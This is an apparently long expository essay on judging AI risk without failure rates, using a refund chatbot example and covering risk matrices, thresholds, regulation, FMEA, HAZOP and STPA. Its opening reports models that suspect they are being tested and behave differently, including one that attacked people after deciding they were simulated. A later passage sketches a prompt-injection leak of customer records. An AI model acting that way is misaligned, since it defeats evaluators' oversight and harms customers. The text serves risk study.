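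For the shop, this could greatly reduce the value of a clean test record. If its 3,000 pilot conversations had been tests, and the model had suspected so in 96% of them, only 120 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 120 clean conversations is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% from all 3,000. The shop could use all 3,000 only if it had separate evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic provides little or no such evidence for Mythos 5.2, on either the size of the effect or its direction.

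A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. After the July incident, UK AISI's researchers investigated the second possibility by rerunning the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

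Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the best argument against dismissing test results altogether. A failure in a test is a reason for concern whether or not the model believed the situation was real, while a clean result is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

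Evaluation awareness also makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reported in October, before the release of Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec reports that it says it suspects it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

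Observing the model in real use avoids the problem only if someone notices the failures. AI companies increasingly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Evaluation awareness weakens test evidence only about failures that depend on the model's choices. If the shop's login system attaches the wrong customer number, the assistant fetches the wrong record whether or not it identifies the situation as a test. A database that someone has left open to the public is also exposed either way.

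### Which problems are particular to AI

Most of these premises also fail in other fields. Updates change ordinary software, its users do things the testers never tried, and hackers study its defences. Terrorists can choose their targets after seeing which ones have guards. A trading strategy can stop working once enough investors copy it. Gutfraind and Bier note that people in engineering, management, medicine, finance and military science often face outcomes they cannot list or probabilities they can hardly quantify.

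Language models make some of these problems worse. One model may handle refunds, medical questions and computer code, so it can fail in many more ways than a program with one job. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the reason for the retraining, and unlike a patch to ordinary software, it leaves no edited lines of code for engineers to review.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for AI systems that behave differently under test, but an imperfect one. The company admitted in 2015 that software in the cars recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Engineers had put that software there on purpose, and an investigator who found it could read what it did. In AI models, evaluation awareness has grown as the models have become more capable in general, according to Cheema, and there is no separate test detector to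 find and remove.

Insurers sell cover against terrorism and banks set interest rates on loans, although their records have many of the same defects as an AI system's. The argument against past frequencies therefore cannot prove that a defective record makes probabilities impossible. Getting from "no disclosures in 1.8 million conversations" to "at most one disclosure next year" requires the five premises, but stating a degree of belief does not, because, as its defenders point out, a degree of belief does not require a frequency. Gutfraind and Bier concede that in theory anyone can express any risk problem in probabilities, and they object that doing so is impractical.

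Anthropic raised its risk rating after a handful of incidents, though it could not have calculated a usable failure rate from them to forecast future harm. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where it had previously said "very low", and explains that the incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. It is hard to tell how much the incidents changed its assessment, because neither rating is a number.

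It is also easier to detect that a past record no longer applies when failures are common than when they are rare. If a new model or a new trick by customers raises wrong refunds from 50 a month to 150, the shop will see the increase in its accounts within weeks. If a new model raises disclosures from one every ten years to one a year, the first year may still pass without one, and the managers could still believe that the old record held.

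## Ratings, risk matrices and thresholds in words

Words such as Anthropic's "low" and "very low" are the most common substitute for a probability. Analysts who have no failure rate usually choose one word for how likely a failure is and another for how bad it would be, then look up the pair in a coloured grid, called a risk matrix, to find a priority. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, name the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service among the bodies that use or recommend the method.

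### How people read "likely"

Most people use probability words fairly consistently, but the same word can mean different things to different people. According to the reviews summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may always take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. The meaning also depends on context, such as how common the reader thinks the event is.

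Official definitions of probability phrases help only a little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that gives each of its phrases a numerical range. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reviews experiments on how people read those phrases. Readers gave widely varying numbers, their ranges for different phrases overlapped, and some put the phrases in the wrong order. They also took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher. Showing them the conversion table reduced the inconsistency only slightly. The official tables also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66–90% in EFSA's table, 66–100% in the IPCC's and 60–90% in NATO's.

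Printing the numbers beside the words works better. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested several formats on 924 people, including a range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people and a NATO scale. Their interpretations matched the scale significantly better when they saw the ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw the words alone.

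Even a probability range is ambiguous if nobody states the period it covers. Suppose the refund assistant discloses customers' records twice a year on average. The chance of at least one disclosure is 86% in a year, 15% in a month and one in 300,000 in a single conversation. Managers could correctly call a disclosure "likely" or "extremely unlikely" at the same rate, depending on the period they have in mind.

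### From two words to a colour

The best-known critique of the grid itself is by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics and found errors that remain even when everyone agrees on what the words mean. The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns, here with cuts at 10% and $1 million:

| | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1 million or more |
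|---|---|---|
| Chance of 10% or more | Medium | High |
| Chance under 10% | Low | Medium |

A risk matrix can rate an 11% chance of losing $110,000 as medium and a 9% chance of losing $900,000 as low, even though the second risk has an expected loss of $81,000, almost seven times the first's $12,100. This ratio has no upper limit, because the same matrix would also rate an 11% chance of losing $1 as medium.

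Cox asked which colourings would at least avoid the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three conditions, with risk defined as probability times loss and both measured from 0 to 1:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and loss never takes a risk straight from green to red.
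- Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

The first condition rules out many matrices. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher probability must go with a smaller loss, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours. Red cells also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells include risks close to zero.

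Together, the three conditions leave only one way to colour a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours:

| | Small loss | Medium loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A risk management article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured risk matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

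The conditions only prevent confusion between red and green, so even the correct colouring can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. With cuts at one third and two thirds, a probability of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 give a risk of 0.27, which is coloured green. A probability and a loss of 0.35 each give a risk of 0.12, which is coloured yellow although it is less than half as large.

Many risks also share a cell, and the matrix doesn't rank them against each other. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

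### When a coin would do better

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse outcomes are rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many settings where people use matrices, because organisations have worked hardest to make serious accidents rare. The refund shop shows the same pattern, since $40 errors occur every day and nobody has yet observed a $500,000 disclosure.

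Cox's example puts all the risks on a line where probability equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and both cuts are at 0.5, a two-by-two matrix gives these ratings:

| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Every medium risk on this line has a product below 0.125, and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

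Analysts sometimes try to make finer distinctions by assigning numbers to the words and multiplying them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such numbers only show the order of the categories, so their products mean nothing. He lists several numbering schemes in use, two of which can rank the same pair of risks in opposite orders. If the five words are numbered 1 to 5, a risk with very high likelihood and very low severity scores 5 × 1 = 5, and one with low likelihood and medium severity scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the words are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first risk scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the second 2 × 4 = 8.

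Krisper also retells an example from Cox that shows a problem with rating each event separately. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical. The ten-pound spill therefore gets the higher priority, although the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

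### The defence of the matrix

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data, the risks of catching 12 infections from blood transfusions in Canada. They took frequencies mainly from blood donors and used their own judgement to score severity from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not rate any smaller risk above a larger one. It did so only when the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this case. They thought organisations should keep using the matrix to prompt discussion, but should not base decisions on its colours alone.

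The practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) likewise argues that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix makes priorities more consistent and keeps a workshop on track. In another article, Talbot adds that critics who study a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs learn little about its use in practice. Better definitions would help with words like "likely", but not with the 11% and 9% risks above, where the grid causes the error even though the inputs are exact.

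People may also misread a matrix that someone else has filled in. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public compared flood risks. Each step on the scales meant a fivefold increase. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on the harder questions, not significantly better than the 7.2 of those who read a short paragraph. In the second, participants averaged 10.4 when the steps were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and 7.6 when they were labelled 1 to 5. The more informative labels also helped participants who had only text and no grid.

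### Bands by orders of magnitude

Labels that multiply allow a better design for the matrix itself. Suppose every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, such as 1% to 10% and $100,000 to $1 million. Moving up one band in probability and down one in loss then leaves the expected loss in the same range, so an analyst can validly add the band numbers. Two risks whose totals differ by one may still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their expected losses differ by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is always right.

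*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses bands of this kind in PRA for AI, a framework for finding hazards by category. Assessors take one "aspect" of a system at a time, such as a capability or a tool it can use, and consider what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. For the shop's assistant, they might ask what harm would become possible if it could read the whole customer database instead of one record at a time.

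The harm may come from the assistant making a mistake, such as fetching the wrong record, or from doing a harmful task well, such as collecting personal details for a fraudster. The assessors then write out each scenario as a chain of steps. In one scenario, an outsider gets a document with hidden instructions into the assistant's knowledge base. The assistant later retrieves it, follows the instructions and sends customer records to the outsider.

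Each scenario gets a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, the environment and other kinds of harm. The scale measures harm to society, and the shop's $500,000 disclosure would not reach the lowest level, which starts at $10 million. The likelihood levels go down in factors of ten from "1 in 1 to 1 in 10" to "1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million", with a last level for events that are practically impossible. Each likelihood applies to a stated period, such as one year or five, which removes the ambiguity about time. The published scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, where the last level begins, so a chance of 1 in a billion has no level.

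A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is still a risk matrix, and it can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. A 90% chance of 600 deaths (540 expected deaths) gets level 5, while a one in 50 million chance of 500 million deaths (10 expected deaths) gets level 6. Many people would accept that order because they think a catastrophe on that scale deserves extra weight. Users should know that the table then expresses a view about values as well as an estimate of risk.

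A report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios would not dilute a severe one. But a system with 20 scenarios at level 7 gets the same overall risk level as a system with one. Searching harder for scenarios can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so a careful assessment may make a system look worse than a careless one would. A second output, which counts the scenarios in every cell, partly corrects for this.

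### What supports a band when there are no data

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. For misuse, the simplest version is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors can use several kinds of evidence for each step. A mathematical proof may show that the system's behaviour has limits, or a red team, a group of testers who attack the system on purpose, may have measured how often one safeguard fails. Assessors can also compare the step with similar events elsewhere or with the framework's reference examples, such as the odds of a natural pregnancy producing triplets. For many steps, they have only expert judgement.

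Suppose the shop's assessors apply this to the document with hidden instructions:

| Step | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider tries it this year | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Judgement |
| The document gets into the knowledge base | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| The assistant obeys it and sends records | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Red team succeeded in 30% of attempts |

Multiplying the low ends gives one in 10,000, and multiplying the high ends gives one in ten. Each step was uncertain by a factor of ten, but the whole chain is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and covers three likelihood levels. The assessors still have to choose among the three, and they cannot determine which is right from the red team's figure.

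Evidence that one step cannot happen is far more useful. If the assistant has no tool for sending data outside the shop, the last step fails however many outsiders try, and the assessors can justify a much lower band. Wisakanto and colleagues call this an argument from inability. The assessors can make it before the system has any operating record because it depends on knowledge of how the system works. They must check it again whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

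Assessors must record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. In a team, they make separate estimates, discuss large differences and keep the highest remaining estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, that examples can anchor their judgement, and that a second team might not reproduce the first team's results. They report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but nobody can yet check most of the estimates against events.

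Assessors can check a numerical band against what happens if events are common enough. If they put 300 unrelated scenarios in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year, they should expect between 3 and 30 of them to happen in a year. If none happens, they have probably set their bands too high, since the chance of such a year is at most 5% if the band is right. They could not run this test on 300 scenarios labelled "unlikely", because the label doesn't give an expected number of events. The test would not work for the lowest numerical bands either, because 300 scenarios would probably produce no events in a lifetime.

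### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards when a model reaches them. A typical threshold is giving "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, meaning substantially more help than the person could get without the model. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats.

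With such a threshold, the developer doesn't have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and can test for the ability before release. But "meaningful" is not defined numerically. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless practice task without the model, and 20 out of another 100 complete it with the model's help. The success rate has doubled, but it has risen by only ten percentage points, and with groups of this size the true increase could be between almost nothing and 20 points. The developer has to decide whether that counts as meaningful.

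Wisakanto and colleagues criticise developers' frameworks for using coarse categories and lacking quantifiable thresholds that would prevent loose interpretation. They also point out that tests can only show the minimum a model can do, since a better prompt or better tools may bring out more. A model that stays below the threshold in testing could therefore be above it in use. To get from a threshold to a probability of harm, analysts also need to estimate things such as how many people would try to cause the harm and how many would succeed. Some have built models to do this.

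### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that used 100 people instead of 50.

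The harm must come from a single incident, so 51 serious injuries in one event would qualify, but 1,000 incidents with one injury each would not. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

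The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These rules are precise, but each developer defines its own capability thresholds, and the law does not specify whether a one in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material".

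Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its final text of July 2025 commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may give the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", a matrix in words or a matrix with numerical ranges. Signatories also define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, decide which level of risk is acceptable and add a safety margin, but the Code does not specify the size of the margin or the acceptable probability.

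| | Fixed in numbers | Left to the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How much help is "meaningful" |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | What probability is "material"; where the capability thresholds lie |
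| EU Code of Practice | No general figure for harm or probability | Form of the estimate; risk tiers; acceptable risk; safety margin |

These choices make it hard to compare developers. One signatory of the Code could rate the risk of a major cyberattack as "moderate", and another could estimate it at between 0.1% and 1% a year. The Code allows both, but a regulator who read the two reports could not tell which company's model was more dangerous.

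## Finding hazards without estimating their probability

Ratings, risk matrices and capability thresholds only help with hazards that someone has already thought of. Engineers have structured methods for finding hazards that don't require failure rates. Gutfraind and Bier recommend several of them for systems built on language models, and note that even small projects can use them without much mathematics.

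### Starting from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each could fail, what effect the failure would have and how anyone would notice. For the refund assistant, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | How the shop would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
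| Login system | Attaches the wrong customer number | Assistant fetches a stranger's record | A customer complains |
| Output filter | Times out on a long reply and lets it through | Reply goes out unchecked | It might not |
| Rule check | Loads an old copy of the refund policy | Shop pays refunds it no longer owes | Monthly accounts |

FMEA is good at revealing hazards like the filter's timeout because the team has to consider every part in turn. Analysts who treat the whole chatbot as one component would probably miss the timeout.

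*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by widening the search to failures that come from people, organisations, attackers and governance, as well as from data, models and tools. For example, changing the documents a chatbot consults can alter its answers even if the model stays the same, and a problem may go uncorrected if staff don't know where to report it.

### Starting from the flows

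A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from whatever moves through the system. The method is common in the process industries, such as chemicals, where the flows are liquids and gases. A team takes each flow and combines it with a set of guide words to imagine how it could depart from what the designers intended. At the shop, one flow is the refund order that the assistant sends to the payment service:

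| Guide word | Departure from the design | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The order never arrives | The customer doesn't get the money |
| More | The order is for $400 instead of $40 | The shop overpays |
| Late | The refund takes three days to appear | The customer asks again and gets a second refund |
| Other than | The money goes to an old bank card | Someone else may receive it |

In the "late" case, every part may be working normally. Bank transfers often take three days, and the assistant correctly reports that the account shows no refund yet. An FMEA team looking for broken parts could easily overlook this hazard.

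Researchers have changed the guide words to suit AI. *EHAZOP* (2024), an analysis of ethical hazards in an assistive robot, compares each of the robot's functions with what its user expects. The team considers what would happen if a function came earlier than expected, had the opposite effect or involved less autonomy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". Decision-makers would spend 90 minutes applying these words to a system, without automated help, to find objections that its safety analysis had not recorded. People still need imagination to use guide words, and *EHAZOP* notes that they can interpret the same word in several ways.

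### Starting from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson with John Thomas, starts from who or what controls each part of a system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw a diagram of the controllers, what they control, the actions they take and the feedback they receive.
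3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe if a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, for example because feedback is missing or the controller has a false picture of the situation.

Suppose the shop wants to avoid paying refunds it does not owe. A simplified diagram, without the rule check, might be:

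```
Managers  ◄── monthly accounts
  │  set refund policy
  ▼
Staff reviewers  ◄── summary written by the assistant
  │  approve or reject
  ▼
Assistant  ◄── customer's claim
  │  orders payment
  ▼
Payment service
```

One unsafe control action is a staff member approving a refund the shop doesn't owe. The diagram shows two possible reasons. Staff see only the assistant's summary, so if the assistant treated a false story about a lost parcel as true, the summary may present it as fact. Staff also never see the monthly accounts, so they don't learn which of their approvals were mistakes. This could be why they stop only half of the wrong approvals that reach them.

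A HAZOP team studying the refund order would probably miss this hazard because the fault lies in the design, which the order follows exactly. The right amount reaches the right account on time.

### Single points of failure in a fault tree

The shop's fault tree for disclosures already showed two single points of failure, the open database and the hijacked platform. The remaining branch seemed to require two failures, a wrong fetch and a miss by the filter, but it left out the login fault that can cause both. Suppose the analyst now adds that fault by writing out the causes of each failure:

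- M: the assistant picks the wrong record by itself.
- F: the filter misses a wrong record because of a flaw of its own.
- L: the login system attaches the wrong customer number, which causes both failures.

The branch then becomes

(M or L) and (F or L)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: M and F, M and L, L and F, and L alone. The two pairs that contain L are redundant, because L is enough by itself. What remains is

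L or (M and F)

The login system is therefore a third single point of failure, even though the original tree showed a safeguard in that branch. The analyst can find this without probabilities, but must notice that the lookup and the filter both depend on the same customer number. An FMEA can reveal this shared dependence if the team traces a wrong number to every component that uses it.

The number of failures in a combination doesn't determine how likely it is. At the rates the shop first guessed, two failures together (a wrong fetch and a filter that misses it) would cause 0.2 disclosures a year, four times the 0.05 caused by a single failure, an open database.

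### Khlaaf's objection and Leveson's case

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems. Engineers developed both methods for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Counting them as if they were random does not reveal the design flaw.

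Khlaaf also objects that FMEA covers defects in components but not failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Machine learning makes the problem harder, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She would use FMEA only within a broader assessment of the whole system, and names STPA among the methods needed to analyse how its parts interact. She would also start the assessment from a defined use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. She thinks it unproductive to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

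Leveson bases the case for STPA on a similar view of accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar assistant whose tools each work correctly but cause harm when used together. The assistant can list events, change them and send emails. Its user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the medical appointment.

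Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such hazards. In their method, analysts list the people the system affects, what each person values and how the system could fail to respect it. Each such failure counts as a loss, such as a leak when the user values privacy or a delay when the user's colleagues value prompt notice. The analysts then turn the most important losses into requirements that software outside the model can enforce.

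Khlaaf's argument is strongest against calculating a failure rate for software from the rates of its parts, and weaker against listing failures in words. A team can record the filter's timeout, which is a systematic fault, without assuming that it happens at random. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts can adapt FMEA, fault trees and STPA to advanced AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the collective behaviour of several agents as a source of failure. But adding this category reminds a team to look for interactions without showing it how, so this part of Khlaaf's objection stands.

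STPA also has limits. According to *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysts still have to adapt it to each task, even though its supporters often describe it as covering all the causes that older methods find and more. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared the standard method with its own extended version, which also models how developers build a machine-learning component and how the component works inside. The standard method took less time but found only some of the hazards that the extended one did. With either version, analysts are unlikely to find a hazard in something their diagram leaves out.

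### Trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three real AI systems: a sepsis alarm for premature babies in the Netherlands, an automatic insulin system in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author carried out all three analyses. For the alarm, she met a developer and a data scientist. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she ran eight interviews and a 15-person workshop.

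For the sepsis alarm, one hazard was that a doctor might trust or misread an imperfect warning and make the wrong diagnosis. Someone auditing only the model could have found its accuracy acceptable and missed this hazard. For all three systems, the analysis also identified the possibility that safeguards would not keep up with retraining, updates or wider use. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the analyses, but no second team repeated them.

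Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to study doctors working with diagnostic AI. They identified five hazards, including doctors relying too heavily on the system or wrongly distrusting it. They deliberately excluded poor data and faults in the algorithm, so a hospital that used only their list would not be prepared for a model that learned from mislabelled scans.

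*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. One hazard is that the tool emails its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. Another is that someone tampers with the description of the system being analysed and so steers the analysis. A shop that asked a language model to write its FMEA would need to consider both.

### Whether analysts agree

Separate teams that use a reliable method on the same system should find much the same hazards, but this is largely untested for AI. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) warns that analysts may draw different control diagrams of the same system, which can greatly change the results, and leaves it to others to compare independent analysts. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts from different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

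Studies in other fields give mixed results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) found that STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than FMEA or fault trees, but took inexperienced analysts longer. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst used each method, so the one using STPA may have been more skilled.

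STPA identified the most risks of the three methods compared in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), but its consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate. The study measured consistency by whether analysts got the same results when they repeated their own work, and accuracy by whether those results matched a reference list.

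In a more direct test of FMEA, two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, reports that the teams did not reach similar conclusions about the possible failures or their severity.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the two teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' estimates may have been more accurate, because hospital staff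 report only a small share of incidents. But underreporting cannot explain why neither team listed missed doses. The refund shop could reduce the risk of similar omissions by giving its team customer complaints and system logs to read before it starts.

### Priority scores and incomplete lists

FMEA teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". This method has the same faults as other rating scales. The shop's team might score a wrong refund 2 for severity, 10 for probability and 4 for difficulty of detection, and a disclosure 10, 1 and 8. Both failures would get a priority number of 80. Yet even at the lowest rate of disclosure the shop's managers consider plausible, disclosures would cost the shop twice as much a year as wrong refunds. Raising the probability score for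 disclosures from 1 to 2 would also double their priority number.

Scorers often disagree by much more than one point. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, individual scores for half of the 34 failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale. Clearer descriptions can reduce this disagreement. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists agreed more closely after they rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios.

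Shebl and colleagues see no need to score possible failures, since a team can benefit from just discussing them. Scores are easier to defend when the failures have already happened. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses an adapted FMEA to decide which detected AI agent failures people should deal with first, and operators can base at least some of the probabilities on counts of those failures.

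None of these methods can show that a list of hazards is complete, but two independent teams can estimate how many they have missed with a calculation that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If its 15 are also half of all hazards, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing.

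The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see. For instance, if both teams assumed that every customer is a person, neither would consider a customer's AI agent that files refund claims day and night, and the estimate of five would not account for it.

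## Design measures and safety cases that do not rest on a failure rate

Once the shop has listed its hazards, it has to choose safeguards, even though it still has no failure rate for the worst hazards. Gutfraind and Bier propose choosing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that people in engineering, medicine, management and military science already use against dangers they cannot quantify. Gutfraind published the catalogue in 2023 as the Risk-Reducing Design and Operations Toolkit (RDOT).

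### The catalogue and how to choose from it

The strategies range from safety margins and red teams to bluffing a cautious opponent. They fall into five overlapping classes:

| Class | What the strategies do | Example at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Prepare a system for surprises | The payment service pays out at most $5,000 a day unless a manager approves more |
| Reactive | Detect trouble early and contain it | An alarm goes off when refunds far exceed the usual number |
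| Formal | Find or reduce risks by a set procedure | Staff complete a checklist before each new version goes live |
| Against adversaries | Make attacks harder or less rewarding | Staff audit randomly chosen claims |
| Multi-stage | Use early steps to improve later decisions | A new version starts with 1% of conversations |

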